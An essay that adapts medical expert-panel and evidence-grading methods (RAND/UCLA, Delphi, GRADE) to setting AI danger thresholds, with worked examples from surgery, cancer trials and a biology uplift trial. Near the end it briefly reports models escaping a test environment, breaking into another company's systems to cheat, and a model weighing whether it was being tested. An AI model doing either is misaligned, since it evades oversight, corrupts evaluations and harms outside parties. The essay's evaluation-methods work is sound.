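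Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn of confounding. For example, a company with an unusually good drug might both attract more expert consultants and earn more favourable recommendations. They found only one study of speciality interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval of 0.92 to 4.77 is too wide to establish a difference.

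Disclosure is the most common and the weakest of the remedies medical organisations have tried. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* (Wyssa, Tramèr and Elia, 2019) examined 110 guidelines. Seventy published disclosures, but only two of those described how the members' conflicts might have affected the recommendations. A reader who learns only that a panellist consulted for a drug company has little idea how much to discount the panellist's opinion.

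Some organisations limit what conflicted members can do. The developers of *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline, told everyone at a meeting about any conflict relevant to the question, so that they could weigh what the member said. They did not let members assess the quality of studies they had written, but did not find it necessary to stop anyone from voting. Other bodies limit the size or number of the conflicts:

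- Since 2015, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the United States has capped its panellists' income from industry at $20,000 a year from one company and $50,000 in total. As *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* explains, the caps cover consulting, speaking fees and shares but leave out research funding and free meals.
- The *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on genetic tests for melanoma describes a rule for people in charge. Chairs and vice-chairs can have no financial ties to affected companies from six months before their appointment until a year after publication. At most 49% of the other members can have permitted ties.

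A rule that most panel members must be free of conflicts of interest works only if somebody enforces it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that had such a rule for their guideline committees. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline in which most committee members disclosed financial ties to the industry.

Some evidence suggests that stricter management of conflicts of interest changes a panel's recommendations. *ENGINE*, a European Hernia Society project on future guidelines, cites two versions of one guideline. After the organisers tightened their rules on conflicts, strong recommendations fell from 27% of the total to 5%. Most of the decline came from strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, where one would expect bias to do the most damage. These fell from 21.5% to 4.3%. This is one before-and-after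 comparison, and other changes between the versions may have contributed.

### Developers as panellists

On a threshold panel, the company that built the model is the closest equivalent to the surgeon. Its staff know the model best, and some hold shares that could lose value if a high rating delayed a release. Developers also currently do most of the assessing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, and found that 68% were internal. In August, Fortune (2026) criticised this arrangement because the companies also decide which failures matter and what the public should know. Experts surveyed about AI thresholds also see conflicts of interest as a problem.

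None of the medical studies had AI experts rate models, so the comparison with surgeons is only an analogy. The bias could also run in more than one direction. Surgeons rated the benefits of procedures they perform, while developers would be rating the danger of products they sell, which gives them a reason to rate it low. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, who study those dangers, might rate them high, and a company's safety researchers might disagree with its executives. The size of the gap is unknown, but organisers could measure it by giving the same scenarios and evidence to a panel of developers' staff and a panel of outsiders, as Coulter did with chiropractors.

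Excluding developers would remove the people with the most information. Even the best current outside assessments make too little use of non-public information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to it. If auditors had that access, developers' staff could present evidence and answer questions without voting, or vote as a minority under an independent chair. But independent evaluators are hard to find, since the same few organisations work for several developers and some receive money from the companies whose models they help evaluate. Civil society groups and people whom an attack would affect could fill other seats. If they behaved like the primary care doctors in Kahan's panels, they would move furthest towards the group's median during discussion, so the organisers would need to publish each group's first-round ratings as well as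 the final ones.

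## Whether panel ratings proved right, and how long they last

Researchers can detect a mistake that several panels share only with evidence the panellists did not have. They have obtained it from later trials and by following patients to see how they fared.

### Carotid surgery and the later trials

When the first RAND/UCLA panel on carotid endarterectomy met in 1984, researchers had completed only one randomised trial of the operation, and they completed six more over the next 14 years. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the panel's ratings with the trial results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted no ratings.

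This is a strong test because the panellists could not have known the results. None of the 44 ratings was refuted, but they were not 44 independent tests. There were only six new trials, and one trial can confirm many neighbouring scenarios. With 95% confidence, 44 independent tests without a failure would rule out an error rate above about 7%, while six would rule out only rates above about 39%.

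The comparison also leaves most of the operations untested, and these may include the harder cases. Researchers tend to recruit fairly typical patients for trials, while doctors most need a panel's advice about atypical ones. The surgeons-only and mixed panels that later rated the same operation disagreed about roughly a third of real patients, yet both might have passed a test limited to the scenarios that trials covered. Chassin and Park also had a stake in the result, since they helped develop the method, according to Fitch and colleagues.

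Ratings depend on the quality of the surgery too, because panellists imagine an average surgeon. Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991), in *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, found that 9.8% of patients in three areas died within 30 days or left hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. They concluded that at that complication rate, the operation is not worth doing even for patients with an appropriate reason to have it. Similarly, a panel's rating of how much a model helps a novice would hold only for the novice, equipment and time limit its members had in mind.

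### Heart patients who went without treatment

In *Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization*, Kravitz, Laouri and colleagues (1995) tested necessity ratings by following patients. From the records of six hospitals in Los Angeles County, they identified 671 people who had coronary angiography in 1990 or 1991 and met the criteria for needing bypass surgery or angioplasty. Some had one of the procedures within a year and others did not. The researchers tracked what happened to them over a median of 797 days, using medical records, county death records and a telephone survey.

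Of the patients who had a procedure, 8.7% died, compared with 15.8% of those who did not. If the procedures caused the whole difference, they prevented about one death for every 14 people treated. The treated patients may have been healthier to begin with, so Kravitz and colleagues adjusted for the extent of artery disease, symptoms, ejection fraction and surgical risk. Treated patients still had about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.86). Among the 374 patients who completed the telephone survey, those who were treated also had less chest pain.

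The main weakness is that patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Doctors may have avoided operating on people who were frail or had another serious illness, in ways the four adjustments do not capture, and some patients may have refused. Timing could also exaggerate the benefit, because patients who died waiting for surgery would count as untreated. The researchers got the same general result when they counted only procedures within 30 days, which makes timing a less likely explanation but does not rule out frailty.

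Even without these problems, the study would support only part of the method. It suggests that patients the panel judged to need a procedure did better if they received it, but it included no other patients. If the procedures lowered death rates just as much for other patients, the panel had not picked out the right people, and this study could not have detected the mistake. Kravitz and colleagues wanted further research to confirm their findings and to test criteria for other procedures.

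### A treatment that trials did not support

The opposite happened with breast cancer. In the 1980s and 1990s, many cancer specialists believed that very high doses of chemotherapy would help women with advanced disease live longer. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors collected the patient's blood-forming cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Studies without randomised control groups suggested that women lived longer after this treatment. Its use for breast cancer in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995.

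Gale and colleagues (2000), in *Delphi-panel analysis of appropriateness of high-dose chemotherapy*, asked nine breast cancer experts to rate the treatment from 1 to 9 in 2,058 scenarios. The panel considered it appropriate for women whose cancer had spread to at least ten lymph nodes but no further. The panel also considered it appropriate for women whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, if the metastases were in "favourable" places, such as the skin or lymph nodes, and their tumours had shrunk or disappeared after ordinary chemotherapy.

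*High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011) later combined the individual records of 866 women from six randomised trials. Five of the trials randomised only women who had responded to initial chemotherapy, so their participants resembled the patients the panel had favoured. Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, a difference of about seven weeks that could easily be due to chance. Women with soft-tissue metastases, which overlap with the panel's favourable sites, seemed to do somewhat better on high doses, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of subgroups examined.

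The results were similar for women whose cancer had not reached distant organs but was likely to return. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011), a companion overview of 15 trials, reports a lower risk of relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.87) but no significant gain in survival (0.94, interval 0.87 to 1.02), and no subgroup that clearly benefited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in a *Correction* to their own meta-analysis, point to a possible exception in the same data, a 33% lower risk of death among women whose tumours lacked both hormone receptors and the protein HER2. The panel's published verdicts divide women by lymph nodes and the sites of metastases, so they could not have identified these women even if the exception is real.

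The trials removed the grounds for calling the treatment appropriate in the groups the panel had chosen, though they do not prove that it never helps anyone. The verdict of "appropriate" did not convey the doubts of Gale and colleagues, who knew that the evidence was poor. They wrote that biases in patient selection made a definitive comparison impossible and that the randomised results available in 2000 contradicted one another.

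High doses delayed the cancer's growth in women with metastatic disease, from a median of 8.3 months to 11.0, so the treatment looked effective to anyone who assumed that the delay would lead to longer life. Evidence about dangerous AI has a similar gap, because written plans like those in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 may not lead to a working weapon.

Enthusiasm for the treatment also delayed the evidence against it. Berry and colleagues report that the trials recruited slowly, and some failed to recruit enough women, partly because people saw high doses as a possible cure. An expert consensus can therefore make it harder to run the trial that would correct it.

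### Checking ratings when the outcome should never happen

Medical researchers can check panel ratings against patient outcomes because those outcomes are common and recorded. At least 58 of the 671 patients in Kravitz's study died in little more than two years, and the county had a record of each death. A panel on AI thresholds would be trying to prevent attacks that have not happened, so it would not have similar records to check its ratings against.

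A long period without an attack would be weak evidence that a panel's estimate was right or wrong. Suppose a panel estimates that a model adds one expected attack every 50 years, and the true figure is one every 500 years. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years is about 82% if the panel is right and 98% if it is wrong, so ten years without an attack would only slightly favour the lower estimate. The result would be even harder to interpret if the company had added safeguards in response to the panel, because the safeguards might have worked or there might have been nothing to prevent. In medicine, a randomised trial can separate these explanations, but it would be unethical to release a dangerous model without safeguards to a control group.

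Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, explain why risk estimates are harder to check than ordinary forecasts. A forecaster who predicts an election eventually learns the result. But the probability that a certain kind of attacker defeats a certain kind of defence depends on assumptions about both, and the outcome of any single attack is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Lorenz and Fritz propose testing whether an estimator meets conditions necessary for reliability. Its estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they should change in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence. A panel that failed such tests would deserve little trust, but one that passed could still be wrong about catastrophes.

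Fitch and colleagues warn that reviewers who know how a patient fared are more likely to judge the care appropriate when the patient did well, even though many other things affect the result. People reviewing an AI company's decision after an attack, or after years without one, could make the same mistake. One safeguard would be to have them judge the evidence the panel had at the time, without telling them what happened next.

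### How ratings go out of date

Fitch and colleagues wrote in 2001 that any set of criteria risks becoming outdated, because panellists rely on the evidence available when they meet. New instruments can make an operation safe for people whom surgeons would previously have turned away, so the scenarios may need to change as well as the ratings. Fitch and colleagues thought that updating criteria in "real time" was an important challenge for the method, and hoped that computers and the internet would help.

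The carotid ratings show how panel ratings can go out of date. Kennedy, Quan and colleagues convened a nine-member Canadian panel to update them with newer evidence. Later, the trials that had confirmed the original ratings began to age. Abbott (2015), in *Bias in the use of randomized trials for carotid stenosis management*, objected that guidelines recommended carotid procedures on the basis of trials 12 to 34 years old. Drug treatment and advice on healthy living had since improved, and Abbott argued that there was no evidence that the procedures helped patients who already received the best current care. *Extra-Cranial Carotid Artery Stenosis*, a later review, classes all past trials of the operation as outdated. The original comparison may have been sound, but the alternative to surgery had changed. AI thresholds that measure a model's help against the tools of 2021 or 2023 can go out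 of date in the same way when people gain access to better tools.

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical update cycle for a clinical guideline is more than two years. In one of its examples, a team in China updated a guideline on choosing artificial lenses for cataract patients, and the assessors' rate of agreement was 66.7% for the new recommendation and 13.3% for the one issued a decade earlier. This is one guideline, and the figures measure what clinicians accept, not what is best for patients.

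### Panel speed and AI progress

According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Larger exercises take much longer. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990.

AI models change considerably in that time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at that rate while experts were at work.

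| Process | Typical duration | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study with three rounds | 3 to 4 months | 1.8 to 2.2 times |
| RAND/UCLA panel with a new evidence review, up to the end of the first round | At least 7 months | At least 3.8 times |
| Update of a clinical guideline | More than 2 years | More than 100 times |

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

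Individual experts have trouble keeping up too. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was already much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR put public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but it used a new and harder set of tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The March estimate was itself very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the models could do most of the tasks. A panel meeting that month would have had to rate rapidly improving models using very imprecise evidence.

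Time horizons mostly measure software work, and nobody knows whether the ability to help with biological weapons grows at the same rate. Some of a panel's judgments would also last longer than others. "Can guide a novice through making a known virus" describes the same ability in any model, so a panel's view of how dangerous that ability is could last for years. Its verdict on whether a particular model has the ability might last only until the next release, or until somebody finds a better way of prompting the same model. A panel could therefore spend months on the threshold but would have to judge each new model in days or weeks.

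### Panels that use language models

Some researchers hope to speed up panels by giving part of the work to language models. The most cautious approach leaves the ratings to people. Nello (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the group agreed with it. For one group, human reviewers rewrote the statements that failed. For the other, an AI system read the comments, looked up evidence and drafted new wording for two researchers to check.

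After the second round, 26 statements had passed in the group with human revisions and 24 in the group with AI revisions. The second group had started lower, with 13 passing compared with 20, because it was more critical. A fairer comparison is the share of failed statements that passed after revision, which was 6 of 8 with human revisions and 11 of 15 with AI revisions, or about three-quarters in both cases. These numbers are too small to establish that the two kinds of revision are equally good. Nello concludes that the AI system substantially reduced manual work, but the study did not measure time, workload or cost.

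A system that rewrites statements until people accept them would also suit a threshold panel poorly, because it could hide disagreement by making the wording vaguer. Organisers could reduce this risk by letting the system clarify definitions and split scenarios but not soften claims.

GUIDE, the system that Lin and colleagues built for clinical guidelines, does more of the preparation. AI agents search for studies, extract the data, assess their quality and draft recommendations, while doctors check the results. In a test on 12 questions from British eye-care guidelines, its recommendations matched the originals 91.67% of the time, equivalent to 11 out of 12. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including about 47 minutes of expert time. Without the experts and the checking agents, the system found 80% of the relevant studies instead of 89%, and its agreement with the original ratings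 of evidence quality fell from 86% to 69%. A RAND/UCLA panel's evidence review takes at least six months, so this kind of help could save more time than faster voting would.

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a panellist. They gave it the questions behind six published consensus documents, on subjects from insomnia to high blood pressure, and it reproduced 95% of the conclusions. They restricted it to evidence available before each panel met, but it could still have learned the published conclusions in training. Another test avoided this problem by comparing the model's ratings of 20 statements about insomnia with new ratings from six clinicians. The model's ratings pointed in the same direction as the clinicians' 95% of the time.

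Speed and Metwally, working at Google, still found that the model's reasoning lacked practical experience. In a later panel on strength and fitness training, the model disagreed with the experts on 4 of 159 items, all of which depended on context that summaries of the evidence did not cover. Such experience could matter on a biological weapons panel, where a central question is whether a novice could carry out a laboratory step that looks easy on paper.

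Lorenz and Fritz went furthest and replaced the whole panel with a model. They gave it several expert personas, had each one estimate a quantity and explain its reasoning, and used another model instance to summarise the answers anonymously before the personas revised them. To check accuracy, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five personas to estimate it in a single round from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. Most of the accuracy disappeared when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which suggests that the estimates relied on the models' existing knowledge of them.

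They also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two about AI and cyberattacks and one about melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. On one ransomware question the simulated answers differed systematically from the human ones, and the researchers found an ambiguity in the wording by reading the personas' written reasoning. They clarified the question and ran the panel again, which would have been expensive with people. But they looked for the ambiguity because the answers did not match, and a similar search might have found ambiguities in questions where the panels happened to agree.

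Two of the results are discouraging for threshold decisions. The true score fell within the personas' plausible range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a regulator could not simply trust those ranges. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. Companies often face this situation when they check whether their newest model has crossed a threshold. Simulated experts are also less independent than human ones, because personas that run on the same model share its training and probably many of its mistakes. If the organisers used the most capable model available, they might be asking it to rate the danger of its own developer's product.

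## Grading the evidence behind a threshold

When a member of a RAND/UCLA panel rates a scenario 5, readers cannot tell whether the evidence is evenly balanced or barely exists. Medical groups that write guidelines avoid this problem by rating the evidence separately from the advice. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an informal group of researchers began developing in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries endorse or use it.

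### From studies to recommendations

A guideline group first specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter to patients. It then decides which of these outcomes are critical, collects the relevant studies and rates its certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as how sure the raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. A group might have high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure and very low certainty that it prevents deaths.

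Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters can lower it for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies reached different results without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
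- **Imprecision:** the studies had too few participants or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished.

Each problem can lower the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* also lists three reasons to raise the rating: a large effect, a larger effect at higher doses, and remaining biases that would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

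*Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005) describes an example from the working group's pilot study that shows how the steps combine. British national statistics recorded 58 poisoning deaths per 100,000 people for each year of treatment with tricyclics, an older type of antidepressant, and one with SSRIs, a newer type. The data were observational, so their rating started at low. The group lowered it to very low because of a serious limitation in how officials had collected the data, then raised it two levels, to moderate, because the difference between the drugs was so large.

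The panel then decides whether to recommend the treatment or advise against it, and whether the recommendation is strong or weak. A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all people would choose that course. The strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. In the *GRADE Handbook* (2013), Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer. Several randomised trials provide high-certainty evidence that the combination extends life by a few months on average. A panel may still recommend it only weakly, because some patients would not accept the side effects for so small a gain.

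Separating certainty about the evidence from the strength of a recommendation would also help with AI. Experts could be sure that a model gives attackers a little help but doubt that this justifies withholding the model. They could also be very unsure whether a model is dangerous and still recommend strong safeguards.

### How well raters agree

In the pilot study, 17 people with experience of other grading systems rated the evidence on 12 medical questions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 for individual outcomes and 0.27 for the overall quality of the evidence on each question. They then met and settled most of their differences, often by adding information missing from the summaries. They most often disagreed about how little data counts as "sparse", and they never agreed on a definition.

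Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, found better agreement after giving raters two training exercises. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. For two raters, reliability rose from 0.31 by impression to 0.66 with GRADE among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters it was at least 0.79 in both groups. These coefficients rise as raters are added, so they are not directly comparable with the pilot's kappas. Several of the researchers had helped create GRADE.

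Pairs of raters who discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating were no more reliable than two raters working separately. An AI company could therefore improve its assessments fairly cheaply by having several trained people grade the same evidence independently, without a meeting.

Agreement was lower in *From the Trenches* (2012), in which Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues applied GRADE to three of their own reviews, on childhood lung infections, shoulder injuries and hip fractures. Two reviewers graded each set of evidence. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, where they could not calculate kappa, the reviewers agreed 58% of the time.

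Raters agreed poorly on precision in all three reviews, with kappas between 0.18 and 0.21. To judge whether an estimate is precise enough, a rater has to know how large an effect would change the decision, and many fields of medicine have no accepted figure. Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set one for each outcome in advance. AI developers' thresholds have the same gap, since they refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without a number. Two raters could read the same uplift study and disagree about its precision because one is looking for a doubling in success rates and the other for a tenfold rise.

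### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE's developers discourage strong recommendations when certainty is low, but guideline groups often make them anyway.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Share with weak or no rated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO), 2007–2012 | 289 | 55% |
| Irish national guidelines, 2019–2022 | 151 | 64% |
| 23 US medical societies, 2019–2023 | 2,303 | 40% |

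The WHO figure comes from *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), the Irish figure from *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023), and the American figure from *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025). The figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the US societies use their own grading systems, and half of the recommendations in the American 40% had no evidence or evidence that nobody had rated.

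Some strong recommendations based on weak evidence are justified, and the GRADE Working Group has identified five situations in which a panel can reasonably make one. The examples are from Chong and colleagues.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A life-threatening condition, with weak evidence that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for bird flu |
| Uncertain benefit and well-established harm | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
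| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, but one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma |
| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, and weak evidence that one is more harmful | Against the possibly harmful option | Certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| Modest benefit and weak evidence of possible catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

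The last situation is closest to the problem of dangerous AI. Suppose a company could release a model with or without filters for dangerous biological requests. Leaving the filters out would bring a modest benefit, such as fewer mistaken refusals for legitimate scientists, but might contribute to a catastrophe. A panel could strongly recommend the filters even if it had very low certainty about the danger. The exception gives less support for withholding the model altogether, because people might lose large benefits.

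Panels could also abuse this exception, since almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause a disaster. The medical panels had some evidence of the harm, though it was weak. A panel on AI should likewise have to identify its evidence and state which exception it is using. None of the Irish guidelines stated which exception they were using. Chong and colleagues could match most of the strong recommendations that had weak evidence to one of the five situations, usually a life-threatening one, but none to possible catastrophic harm.

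WHO's recommendations fitted the exceptions much less often. In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence (study quality)*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016) examined the 160 strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty. They judged that only 25 met one of the exceptions and that another 73 should have been weak. Most of the rest were statements of good practice or had better evidence than the panels had recognized.

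Chong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some panellists worried that doctors or governments would ignore a weak recommendation, and countries do adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its weak ones. Similarly, people advising an AI company may overstate their advice if they expect executives to disregard "we weakly recommend more safeguards". After a few such cases, executives will have reason to discount their later advice.

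Calling a guideline a consensus may make panels more likely to issue strong recommendations on weak evidence. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, studied guidelines from two US heart associations and the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which label some recommendations as consensus-based. Among recommendations with low-quality evidence, 37% of those labelled as consensus were strong without meeting an exception, compared with 25% of the others. The organisations mostly use the label where evidence is scarce, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Still, evidence would be scarce for almost everything a panel on AI thresholds rated. Yao and colleagues also argue that the distinction between consensus-based and evidence-based guidelines is misleading, because every guideline panel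 has to weigh evidence and reach agreement.

### Grading a trial of laboratory novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 76 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet but no AI. Another 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of a potentially dangerous procedure.

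The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on some lesser measures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis in which they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

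To grade this evidence, a panel would have to decide which question to answer. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a target for the certainty rating as a separate step. The panel could ask whether AI at least doubles the chance of completing the sequence, either for novices like those in the trial using mid-2025 models or for a determined attacker using December 2026 models.

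**Risk of bias.** An independent statistician assigned the trial's participants to groups, the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Participants unavoidably knew which group they were in. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but they had no authority over the design. These concerns are small, so the rating can stay at high.

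**Inconsistency.** Earlier hands-on studies were rare and very small or short, so there is little to compare the trial's results with. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol when they used AI. If 10 in 100 people would have succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about 34 in 100 with AI. GRADE raters would assess writing a plan and carrying it out as separate outcomes, so this finding would not count as contradicting the trial.

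**Indirectness.** The trial is fairly direct evidence about novices like the participants, but less direct evidence about a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also broke the procedure into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But an attacker might have more time, more skill at prompting and better software to help the model. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models have also changed since the trial, in which the newest Anthropic model was Claude Opus 4.1. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. Together, these differences justify taking two levels off the rating.

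**Imprecision.** Only nine people completed the sequence. The ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the interval covers success rates with AI from about 2% to 17%, which includes a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculated that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. A rater could reasonably lower the certainty by one or two levels. If the panel had asked about a tenfold increase, the same data would be precise enough, since the interval excludes it by a wide margin.

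**Publication bias.** Hong and colleagues registered this trial before it began and published an unimpressive result, which is reassuring. But companies also run uplift studies internally and choose which to publish, so the wider evidence could be selective, and one trial isn't enough to judge how selective.

There is no reason to raise the rating, because the effect was not large and people who used AI more heavily did not do clearly better. One reasonable set of grades would be:

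| | Novices with mid-2025 models | A determined attacker with current models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two |
| Imprecision | Down one or two | Down one or two |
| Publication bias | No change | No change |
| Certainty | Moderate or low | Very low |

The trial does not prove that a company's latest model is safe, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is still good evidence that beginners in 2025 did not suddenly become competent when they gained access to a chatbot. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

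### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

Companies rely more often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and on red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Neither normally compares people with and without the model. Under the criteria that Atkins and colleagues adopted after their pilot, evidence from neither a trial nor an observational study starts with a rating of very low. That rating seems fair for evidence of uplift. Models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks before Hong's trial, yet novices with those models still struggled in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

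Benchmarks can be much stronger evidence about the model itself when the model succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that, but one that fails might have succeeded with different prompts or tools. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can change results greatly. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

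A panel should therefore grade "the model can do this" and "the model cannot do this" as separate claims. One successful test may give high certainty that the model can do something, while a hundred failures may give only low certainty that it cannot. GRADE's usual domains do not cover elicitation well. The closest is indirectness, because the model in a test may be poorly equipped compared with the one an attacker might use.

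Red-teaming reduces the problem if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible in principle, particularly if testers can retrain the model or use a version without safety training, but they think evaluators probably cannot match a hostile state. Red-teamers are also experts who can spot and correct a model's mistakes, so their success is indirect evidence of what novices could do with it. In CSIS's guide, Musheno recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, because help that is useless to one may be decisive for another.

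Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another company's systems, and obtained information there that helped them cheat. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a new model had considered whether it was being tested in almost every case of one evaluation.

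### What companies leave unexplained

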